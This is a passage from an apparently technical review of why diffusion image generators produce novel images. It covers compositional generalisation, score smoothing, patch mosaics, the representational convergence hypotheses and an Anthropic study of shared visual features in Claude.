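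The gap was much wider on photos of celebrities. A model whose training photos included no women with hats still failed to draw one from an ordinary prompt after 2 million steps, but adding the internal vectors made it draw one from about 500,000 steps. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A generator that draws a solid clock for the prompt "a melting clock" may still be able to draw a melting one.

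Incomplete captions made the problem worse. Park and colleagues trained models on red triangles but hid the word "red" in some of the prompts. As they hid it more often, the models asked for a blue triangle drew a purple one, and eventually a red one. The researchers compare this to a leading generator of the time that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. If captions rarely mention that strawberries are red, training does little to teach the network to separate the colour from the fruit.

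### Local conditional scores

These experiments show when recombination succeeds but not how a single network does it. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proposes that the score at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions in the prompt. In symbols, for pixel $i$,

$$s_t(x\mid c)_i=\nabla\log p_t\big(x_{N_i}\mid c_{L_i}\big)_i$$

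where $N_i$ is the set of relevant pixels and $L_i$ the set of relevant conditions. If a user specifies nine positions for objects, the pixels around one position should respond to that position and ignore the other eight. The network then has nine small problems of a kind it has solved before. Bradley proved that when each condition controls its own separate set of pixels, a score of this form is exactly equivalent to the kind of composition in the earlier paper. The idea extends patch-based theories of novelty, which did not cover flexible prompts.

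Bradley trained three models on CLEVR pictures with one to three objects, then specified more than three positions. The models differed only in how they received the positions. A model that received every position on a grid could place up to seven objects. It had the local form, with pixels responding mainly to nearby positions. A model that received the same information as a list never placed more than three objects, and one that received only a single position for each training picture never placed more than two. In both of these models, the scores near an object either depended on distant positions as well or did not respond to any position.

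The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Bradley, who rebuilt the model that had reached only two objects. The new version processed overlapping patches, each with access only to the positions inside it. Trained on the same pictures and labels, it could place nine objects. The same change raised the list model's limit from three to nine, although that model often put objects slightly out of place. Locality can therefore cause this kind of generalisation, at least when the model is conditioned on positions.

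It is much less clear that SDXL works this way. When Bradley prompted it for a horse between a dog on the left and a cat on the right, each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the picture, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Any separation between concepts would have to be in the network's internal features. Bradley measured how each of 24 phrases shifted those features and compared the directions of the shifts, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pairs of phrases from the same category, such as two animals, averaged 0.41 to 0.47, and pairs from different categories averaged 0.27 to 0.33.

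Bradley treats this gap as evidence of separation, but the evidence is weak. The theory requires a similarity of zero between every pair of concepts, and 0.27 is well above that. The ratio between the two averages was 1.4 to 1.6 in the internal features, only slightly better than 1.42 in the finished pixels.

Concepts that affect each other need a different account. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the example of a peacock eating rice. A model that has never seen this may have seen chickens eating rice, and both birds have beaks. If it represents pictures in layers, from whole objects down to parts, it can take the interaction between beak and rice from the chicken and the tail from other pictures of peacocks. They prove that a model can reach a new combination if each part gets the kind of inputs it had in some training combination, which can differ from part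 to part. A model could reach a melting clock in the same way, taking the droop of a thin disc from a slice of melting cheese. The theorem assumes that pictures arise from such a layered process, with few connections between the parts.

### Continuous outputs and complete labels

Some types of generator recombine concepts better than others. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared DiT, a diffusion model, with MaskGIT, which fills in missing visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Both were trained on photos of faces with only four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. These included blonde women who weren't smiling and smiling men with black hair. When asked for a blond man who wasn't smiling, DiT produced a convincing face, while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted one.

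To find the cause, they changed one part of the design at a time, mainly on simple shapes. Using a discrete or a continuous image compressor made little difference, and neither did training the model to fill in gaps. Performance improved most when they made MaskGIT predict continuous numbers instead of choosing among fixed tokens. Switching from that to a diffusion objective helped only a little more. Adding a second, continuous objective to MaskGIT also recovered part of the missing ability.

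Farid and colleagues can only speculate about the reason. A continuous loss may give partial credit for a nearly correct answer, while a loss on discrete tokens gives none for a wrong token. Token-based models can still recombine concepts, since DALL·E predicted discrete tokens and produced the accordion tapir, although it had far more varied training data than these small models.

Even DiT failed on several unseen combinations when the researchers randomly left out each label 10% of the time during training, although they supplied every label in the test. Replacing exact values with rough categories, such as "red" for a particular shade, made the results less stable. Ordinary captions also use rough categories, and they leave out far more than a tenth of what a picture shows. The problem should be worse for melting than for colour, because the GPIC captioning prompts request colour and never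 mention melting.

### How many combinations a model needs to see

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much of the full set of combinations a model must see. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on drawings of simple shapes, with exact labels for size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. For each pair of properties they made a grid, with the values of one along one side and the values of the other along the other side. They trained on some of the cells and tested on four categories:

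- A: combinations from the training set
- B: unseen combinations of values that had each appeared in training
- C: combinations with one value outside the training range
- D: combinations with both values outside it

Every value within the range appeared in at least one training combination, so a failure in category B had to come from the pairing.

The grid had 32 cells, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. The researchers fixed the total number of pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many cells the pictures came from. Accuracy in category B rose as the pictures covered more cells, even though each cell then had fewer pictures. Adding more pictures of the same cells did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 pictures spread over 75% of the cells, the model got every unseen combination right.

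A further experiment with up to eight shapes and 16 colours suggests that accuracy on unseen combinations depends on how many colours each shape appears in. When each shape appeared in only two colours on average, accuracy was about 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, depending on the setting, and with six or more it was 100%. A network trained on shapes in only two colours each is less likely to learn that colour can vary freely. By this reasoning, 10,000 pictures of melting candles would teach a generator less about melting in general than a few hundred pictures each of melting candles, snowmen, chocolate, cheese and plastic.

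Variety helped with some pairs of properties but not others. For colour and count, accuracy on count rose from 38.2% when training covered a quarter of the cells to 97.4% when it covered three quarters. For shape and count, neither property improved, and even at the higher coverage the model got only 10% of the shapes right. In most of its pictures the objects touched and the measuring software merged them into one, so measurement error may explain some of this failure. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also found counting especially hard to learn from little data, and reports that success on new combinations collapses as researchers withhold more of them from training.

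Outside the training range, the models did much worse. This is how the model for position and size performed after training on 75% of the cells:

| Category | Position correct | Size correct |
|---|---|---|
| B: both values in range, new pairing | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| C: size out of range | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| C: position out of range | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| D: both out of range | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The concepts were only partly separate. In the second row, an impossible size left the position intact, as one would expect from separate concepts. In the third row, however, an unfamiliar position ruined the sizes, even though the requested sizes were all familiar. In a model with four properties, an out-of-range position also cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, while colour stayed at 100%.

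Models that had learned only one property didn't get far beyond their training range either. After training on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, they could usually draw a radius of 24 but not 27. Models trained on pictures of two to seven objects drew the right number of objects for 52.5% of requests for zero, one, eight or nine, but results varied widely between training runs. Rotation was the least predictable. Four of ten runs handled every unseen angle, and three failed badly near the angle farthest from their training range. Increasing the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference for any of the four properties tested. Flow matching did worse on average than noise prediction on all four.

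This limits what recombination can explain. A generator that has seen objects droop slightly and objects collapse into puddles may be able to generate every stage in between. If it has seen only slight drooping, these results give little reason to expect that it can generate a convincing puddle.

### Whether the combination was really new

One objection is that a commercial generator may have been trained on web images of the supposedly novel combination. This is almost certainly true of melting clocks, which Salvador Dalí painted in 1931 and which have been widely reproduced. Intuition is a poor guide to which other combinations are in the training data. Bradley gave a cat eating sushi as an example of something probably absent from the training data of large generators, then searched the training captions of a model trained on about 50 million Flickr pictures. One caption described a restaurant-like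 room with a mural of a cat eating sushi.

The search found no equivalent for a dog eating a croissant, an octopus flying through outer space or a cow jumping over a candlestick. A few captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", including one about a page of crests in an old book, but none described a cow jumping over a candlestick. The model still produced some plausible pictures of that scene. Its training data may well have included similar scenes, because nursery rhymes have a cow jumping over the moon and a boy jumping over a candlestick, but combining those is what the recombination view predicts the model would do.

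Bradley considers this evidence preliminary. A keyword search covers only the captions, which leave things out, and it misses different wording, such as a calf leaping over a candle. To be sure a combination is new, researchers have to control the training pictures, as Okawa, Park, Farid and Sethi did with their colleagues. Their models could not have copied a small blue triangle or an unseen pairing of colour and shape, because no such picture was in the training data.

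But the withheld combinations had close neighbours in the training data, so a model might have succeeded by blending those neighbours without separating the concepts. *CoInD* (2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no properties and one missing combination. When asked for the missing combination, a standard diffusion model produced something in between the combinations it had seen. It produced the right result only with an added constraint that kept the properties independent. Success on a withheld combination therefore rules out copying the whole picture, but the model may still have blended similar examples.

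Most of these models received a label for each concept, which is a more serious limitation for the question of whether generators learn concepts without instruction. Okawa and colleagues used codes instead of text so that a text encoder could not mix the concepts up. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also meant that someone had already divided the pictures into shape, size and colour, which is explicit instruction. Commercial generators get no separate code for melting. When researchers made the labels more like real captions, by hiding words or leaving out properties, recombination became slower or failed.

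In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found reusable concepts without such labels. They gave a trained model one picture of an unfamiliar combination, added noise to it and followed the unconditional score uphill to the nearest peaks of probability. At high noise levels, many similar pictures share one peak, which can act as a general concept. For both coloured digits and faces, combining the most relevant peaks gave better pictures of the new combination than using the closest class from training. The method needs a picture of the combination to start from, so it doesn't show that a text prompt could have combined the same concepts.

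## The view that novelty comes from smoothing and from recombining patches

In the recombination view, a generator has separate concepts to combine. A rival explanation, which does not require such concepts, attributes new pictures to the particular ways in which real networks fall short of learning their training pictures perfectly. A network that did learn them perfectly could only reproduce them.

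### Why a perfect network would only copy

Developers train a generator on a finite list of pictures, and for any such list the loss has an exact minimum. Call the training pictures $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and let $s$ be the strength of the noise. Leaving captions aside, the score that minimises the loss at a noisy picture $x$ is

$$\nabla\log p_s(x)=\frac{1}{s^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i-x\Big)$$

where $w_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is training picture $y_i$ with noise on top. The score points from the noisy picture towards a weighted average of the training pictures. The closer $x$ comes to one of them, the larger that picture's weight becomes and the harder the score pulls $x$ towards it. By the last step one picture has practically all the weight, and the result is a copy of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude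 that anything original in a generator's output must come from its failure to learn this ideal score.

Large generators reproduce some of their training pictures. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) report in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that copying appears when the training set is small for the size of the network. When generators don't copy, their results are still surprisingly consistent. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), two generators often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise, even if they trained on separate parts of a dataset. They can't both be copying, because they have no training picture in common.

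### Two training points

The whole process fits on a line if each "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The exact score is then

$$\frac{\tanh(x/s^2)-x}{s^2}$$

The $\tanh$ term is the weighted average of the two training points. At $x=0.2$ and $s=0.3$ it equals 0.977, because there is a 99% chance that the point came from +1. The score is therefore about 8.6, which pulls the point strongly to the right. As the noise falls, the average gets closer to 1, and the point ends at +1, as does every other point to the right of zero. Every point to the left ends at −1.

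The exact score has a cliff in the middle. At this noise level, the weighted average climbs from −0.98 to 0.98 between $x=-0.2$ and $x=0.2$. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studies what happens when a gentler slope replaces the cliff. For $x$ between $-(1-\delta)$ and $1-\delta$, the smoothed score is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{x}{s^2}$$

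and outside that stretch it stays almost the same as before. The number $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to the noise, and a smaller $\delta$ at a given noise level means more smoothing. For simplicity, let $\delta=s$.

At $x=0.2$ the smoothed score is 0.95, about a ninth of the exact one. The point still moves right, but too slowly to reach +1 before the noise runs out. Its path follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=-s\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{x}{s^2}=-\frac{x}{1-s}$$

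which keeps $x/(1-s)$ constant. That ratio starts at 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, so when $s$ reaches zero the point is at 0.29, a value that was not in the training set. A point that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.71.

Smoothing still allows copying in this example, because any point that starts at 0.7 or beyond lands on +1. If the points at $s=0.3$ are distributed like noisy training points, about 84% of them end exactly on −1 or +1. Halving $\delta$ reduces that to 69%. No point ends outside the range from −1 to +1.

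Chen's ICLR 2026 paper also gives a reason for networks to learn the smoothed version. Developers often train with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. In a simple two-layer network with one input, this effectively penalizes the learned function for bending. Chen proved that, at low noise, the smoothed score bends almost as little as any function can while fitting the exact score to within a small error. Removing the cliff reduces accuracy only slightly because noisy training points rarely fall near it. At $s=0.3$, such a point is about 130 times as likely to land near +1 as near zero.

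### From a line to pictures

Chen (2026) gave a less technical account for Google that July in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*. Chen compares noisy pictures to gas particles drifting around a room, and the score to a force field that moves them into place.

A picture consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The recognisable pictures lie on the data manifold, which is something like a thin curved sheet in a much larger space. The exact score is already close to a straight line in the directions towards the sheet, so smoothing hardly changes it there and noisy pictures still reach the sheet. Along the sheet, the score changes abruptly between training pictures, as in the two-point example, and smoothing lets pictures end up between them. Such a picture should be both sharp and new. Stopping the exact process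 early would instead leave training pictures with some noise still on them.

Smoothing has to act on the score for this to work. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) found that smoothing the score spread samples along the manifold, while smoothing the probabilities pushed them off it.

Chen tested the idea on small networks. When the training points were evenly spaced around a circle, the new points fell on nearly straight lines between neighbours, so the output formed a polygon. With eight training points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is 0.92 from the centre, and with 32 points it is 0.995, so the interpolation is good only where the training points are dense. Further tests used curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, whereas the latent grid of Stable Diffusion 3 has 16,384 numbers even for a small picture. The images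 on a straight line between a photo of a clock and a photo of a candle are double exposures, with a faint clock over a faint candle. Google's article suggests that a generator could find a new cat between two known ones, but the experiments in the paper did not use photographs.

Weight decay isn't essential, since Chen's networks also smoothed the score without it. Networks also miss the exact score because developers stop training before the networks reach it. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe experiments in which networks began to produce good pictures after a training time that hardly depended on the size of the training set. Copying began later, after a time that grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) adds that a network can overfit its training objective and still generate new samples, so a low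 training loss doesn't prove that the network copies.

### Patches that follow different training pictures

Kamb and Ganguli attribute novelty to limits on the information a network can use. They studied convolutional networks, an older design for image generators, which have two such limits, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no direct information about where in the picture a patch lies.

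They worked out the best score that is possible under both limits. The exact score compares the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. Theirs compares the patch around each pixel $u$ with every patch $\varphi$ of the same size, from any position in any training picture. The estimate of the clean pixel is

$$\hat{x}(u)=\sum_{\varphi}w(\varphi\mid\text{patch around }u)\;\varphi_{\text{centre}}$$

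where $w$ is the probability that the noisy patch came from $\varphi$. The pull still strengthens itself as the noise falls, but it now does so separately in each part of the picture. One corner may settle on a patch from one training picture while the opposite corner settles on a patch from another. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The exact score could produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, because six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre. A lone black pixel on white is not allowed, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with picture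 size.

The formula also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained convolutional networks and compared the results on four standard datasets of small pictures, including handwritten digits, clothes and celebrity faces. Median agreement ($r^2$, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.89 and 0.96. They first had to measure how the window shrinks in the trained networks as the noise falls. An independent study, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also combined local denoisers and came closer to the output of trained networks than earlier methods had.

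The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same ones from the same noise. Late in the process, the window is less than about 5 pixels wide, so a patch can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves are elsewhere in the image.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory beyond pictures made of continuous numbers by deriving a similar patch-matching rule for models that recover pictures from corrupted tokens. The effect weakens in small datasets when the patches are large or the token vocabulary is big, presumably because few patches resemble each other closely enough to swap.

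### Where attention breaks the formula

Most current generators also use attention between parts of a picture, so distant regions can affect each other directly and locality no longer holds. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such network, trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. Median agreement fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the exact score. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating a foreground from a smoother background. In another group, the network's pictures were coherent but looked little like the formula's predictions.

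The formula describes networks with attention better early in training than later. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found median agreement of about 0.85 to 0.93 for such networks, including diffusion transformers, the type behind many recent generators, in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. Agreement peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. These networks therefore seem to learn local patterns first and then something that patches don't capture.

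Hunt and colleagues also showed mathematically that a patch formula copies when the noisy patch carries more information about its source than is needed to pick one picture out of the training set. This threshold is about 20 bits for a million pictures and about 31 bits for the 3 billion used to train MOSS-Image. Patches become more informative as noise falls during generation, so the window has to shrink to avoid copying. Networks follow this boundary closely early in training.

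However, *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* identifies a narrow stage in the middle of the process when any method that uses only small windows of the image must fail. This may be when the network has to determine what the whole picture shows.

### The match between network and data

Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the network's convolutional design, while Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training images, in which nearby pixels tend to vary together. They computed the best possible linear denoiser, which has no built-in restriction to nearby pixels, and found that it relied on them much as trained networks do. The pattern was very different on more specialised datasets. In aligned faces, for instance, distant pixels also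 matter because the eyes and mouth are always in about the same places.

Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither smoothing nor recombining patches fully explains novelty. They trained several versions of a U-Net, a common convolutional network, on the same 1,000 photos of celebrities. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times internally, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, which gives each pixel a larger window, mostly copied the training photos. A version that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Even with the window unchanged, a version with fewer internal channels produced blurry faces.

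All these networks were trained on the same pictures, so the statistics of the data can't explain the differences between them. Nor can locality explain the difference between the standard and blurry versions, which had the same window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a generator succeeds only if the kinds of function that are easy for its network to learn match the kinds of picture it has to produce. In their clearest example, a network restricted to linear operations learns only the average picture and how pairs of pixels vary together. It therefore produces the same output for any two datasets that share those statistics, however different the pictures look.

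The experiment was small, and 1,000 photos make copying unusually easy. By Hunt and colleagues' rule, telling that many photos apart takes only about 10 bits, which a large window could easily supply. The results don't establish how much these design choices matter with billions of pictures. But because blurry faces are smooth too, the results make it hard to treat smoothing as a general recipe for good pictures.

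### The dispute over calling this creativity

Several of these papers use the word "creativity", usually in a narrow sense. Levine and Weiss define it as the ability to generate realistic pictures that differ from the training data. Chen's paper calls interpolation between training points perhaps the simplest meaningful form of creativity. Google's article puts the word in quotation marks and suggests that the phenomenon may be a predictable mathematical result.

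In Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, the journalist Tom May accepts the mathematics but rejects the word "creative". He argues that painters such as Van Gogh and Monet had reasons for what they did, while a generator that stops between two training pictures is "doing geometry, not self-expression". He also points out that a proof of novelty does not settle whether companies should have trained on artists' work without permission or payment.

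Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher, takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*. He thinks human and AI creativity may not be so different, because people also assemble things from what they have seen and experienced. The physicist Giulio Biroli is more cautious in the same article, calling Kamb and Ganguli's work an important part of the story but "not the whole story".

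Much of this disagreement is about what "novelty" means, which no experiment on image generators could settle. The factual claims are easier to judge. May credits Google with a useful correction to the idea that generators stitch together stolen fragments, but Chen's proofs concern evenly spaced points on a line and don't cover commercial generators. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic is also fairly close to a collage, though the network sets each pixel separately to fit its surroundings.

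### What this explains about a melting clock

A picture of a melting clock contains pieces of metal rim, parts of numerals, shiny highlights and rounded drips. These probably all occur in ordinary training pictures, and a patch mosaic could combine them without any concept of melting. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that generates new images by matching patches from a single picture, without any training. A picture's novelty is therefore poor evidence that the generator has a concept of what it shows.

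It is harder to explain how the pieces fit together. In a convincing picture, the clock sags over the edge of a shelf and the numerals stretch with the dial. Patches 5 pixels wide are too small to produce this arrangement, so it has to come from the larger patches used earlier, when the picture was noisier. But a large patch showing a drooping dial is available only if the training set includes one, perhaps from a reproduction of Dalí's painting. Smoothing has a similar problem, since a melting clock may be far from any other training picture. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that smoothing that ignores the structure of the data should interpolate poorly at such distances.

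Another difficulty is that neither Chen's formula nor Kamb and Ganguli's includes the prompt. Captions also add to the original puzzle, because the exact minimum of the loss for a given caption averages only over the training pictures with that caption. A long caption often belongs to just one picture, and a network that reached the exact minimum would reproduce that picture when given its caption. The loss doesn't specify what to draw for a prompt that was never a training caption, so if "a melting clock" were such a prompt, two networks could both reach the exact minimum and draw completely different things for it.

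A generator's output for a new prompt therefore depends on how its network extends what it has learned to unfamiliar text vectors. Smoothing could apply here as well. If similar vectors lead to similar pictures, the output for "a melting clock" might draw on pictures captioned "a melting candle" and "a clock on a shelf". But the network would have to take the drooping from the first and the dial from the second, or it might equally draw a solid candle on a shelf. People who think generators need concepts can reply that making this selection reliably for many objects is what it means to have a concept of melting.

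The experiments of Park and colleagues support that reply. If their large red, large blue and small red circles are at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with colour on the first axis and size on the second, simple interpolation can only reach points in the triangle between them. The small blue circle, at (1, 1), is outside that triangle, yet some of the models drew it. Patches could supply the blue and the curved edge, but the patch formula contains nothing like the internal "blue" vector that also produced these circles. However, the models of Sethi and colleagues usually failed not far beyond the sizes and positions in their training data, which is what we would expect if they were mainly interpolating.

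Both explanations may be partly right, at different stages of generating the same picture. In Bradley's experiments with simple shapes, the requested positions had the most influence at high noise. At low noise, all the models switched to local denoising that depended little on the requested positions. SDXL also relied on nearby pixels, particularly at low noise, and its internal features separated concepts most clearly at high noise, though Bradley describes the SDXL results as only suggestive. A prompt might therefore establish early on that a soft clock hangs over a shelf, and patch matching might later supply the grain of the wood and the shine on the metal.

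## The view that text and pictures share one structure, and the tests of transfer

If a generator turns similar text vectors into similar pictures, it can draw an unfamiliar word correctly only when words with similar vectors name things that look alike. This seems to hold for "melting", "dripping" and "sagging". But a text encoder can learn its vectors from text alone, so the match between those vectors and how things look needs an explanation. On the shared-structure view, the match arises because text and pictures come from the same world, and a network trained on either learns how that world is organised.

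### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave this view its best-known form. It proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. On this view, a photo of a melting candle and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same event.

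Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because large models have to handle many tasks, and fewer ways of representing the world work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also acknowledge a less interesting cause, that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human thinking.

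They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network trains by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. For two observations $a$ and $b$, the best such network produces vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ that satisfy

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

The left side measures how similar the vectors are. The logarithm measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict. Suppose candles and melting each appear in 1% of scenes. By chance they would appear together in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.2%, which is 20 times as often, the logarithm is 3.0. If clocks are as common as candles but melting clocks appear in only 0.001% of scenes, the logarithm is −2.3. These frequencies are the same in the pictures and in the descriptions,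 so a vision network and a language network would both put melting close to candles and far from clocks.

The proof assumes that descriptions lose no information, but a real caption leaves out almost everything in the picture. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement between two networks is limited by how much information their inputs share. Consistent with this, they found that agreement between language and vision models was higher when the captions were more detailed.

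If the hypothesis is right, sentences should help to train vision models, and a language model should encode some information about how things look even if it was never trained on pictures. Captioned pictures might then mainly make learning faster. Huh and colleagues cite some supporting evidence. In one experiment, a single linear map between a vision model and a language model was enough for the pair to caption pictures. In another, a language model wrote programs that drew pictures, and researchers used those pictures to train a decent vision model.

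*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts the similarity between networks but rejects the Platonic account of it. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. An image generator could benefit from the similarity on either account, if the similarity is close enough.

### How closely two networks agree

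Researchers can't compare vectors from two networks number by number, because the vectors differ in length and their axes have different meanings. They compare which items each network puts close together. A vision model processes $n$ pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each item $i$, researchers list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists:

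$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means all the lists are identical. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and lists of ten neighbours. The score rose as either the language model or the vision model improved, but it only reached 0.16, so the two lists shared an average of 1.6 items. Random lists would share about 0.1 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

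Part of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two problems. Many similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer vectors, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

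To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they belonged to the wrong pictures, and repeated the entire procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. If $q$ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, they replace the original score $T$ with

$$T_{\text{calibrated}}=\max\left(\frac{T-q}{1-q},\,0\right)$$

Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole arrangement. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular such measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

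*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while the other measures cover the whole set and depend on numerical similarities. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set without using exact distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, like the shortest road network that joins every town in a country, and then it counts the links that both networks share. This agreement also grew with the models' ability, so convergence isn't limited to small neighbourhoods.

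They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. Each link counted with a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_1-\log D_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. As they made $\tau$ smaller, agreement fell and the trend flattened. Some of this was bound to happen. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 at the most tolerant setting, $\tau=1$, but about 0.00007 at the middle one, $\tau=0.01$. Few people would expect networks with different designs and data to match that closely.

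A more damaging criticism is that the test used too few pictures. In a set of 1,024, a picture's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. Both lower scores are still far above chance, which also falls as the set grows. By contrast, two models of the same type, such as two vision models, kept agreeing on the larger sets.

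In a larger set, each item has closer neighbours under each model's own measure of similarity. For a photo of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement held up only when the neighbour lists grew with the set, for example to the nearest 1%, or 150,000 of 15 million pictures. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They suspect that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study is this same coarse agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. They also found that the trend levels off with recent language models, and that richer captions did not close the gap.

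Coarse agreement would still help an image generator. It could put "a melting clock" in the right general area, near clocks and near soft, dripping things, but the generator would have to learn the details of how a dial bends from pictures.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that two networks may agree because both react to things that merely tend to occur together. Larger test sets can't rule this out. If a network responds similarly to candles, wax and dim rooms, a similarity score cannot determine which of them the response represents. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

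### The same features for prose, ASCII art and code

Interventions provide evidence of that sort. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, October 2025) is a preliminary report from Anthropic on how its Claude language models process pictures made of text. The researchers used ASCII art, which consists of typed characters, and SVG, a code that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for those that respond to recognisable things.

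One feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the @ signs that formed the eyes of an ASCII face, and to the small circles that formed the eyes of an SVG face. The researchers had removed any comments that could identify the parts. The response depended on context. An @ sign alone did not trigger it, and neither did an SVG eye that came before the outline of the face in the code. The features were also sometimes wrong. When the researchers moved the curves of a dog's mouth elsewhere in the code, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

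Tarng and colleagues then asked a Claude model to draw a face similar to a smiley and suppressed a feature associated with writing the word "smile". The model drew a frown, or a straight mouth when the suppression was half as strong. Strengthening a "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences, so some features the model uses for words also control the shapes it draws.

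This is better evidence of a shared concept than a similarity score, but it covers less than it seems to because ASCII art and SVG code are both text. Claude's training text probably includes many SVG files with comments such as "left eye". Features that respond when the model reads about something also worked less well for steering than features associated with producing the word. This evidence doesn't show whether an image generator that works on pixels or latents has similar features.

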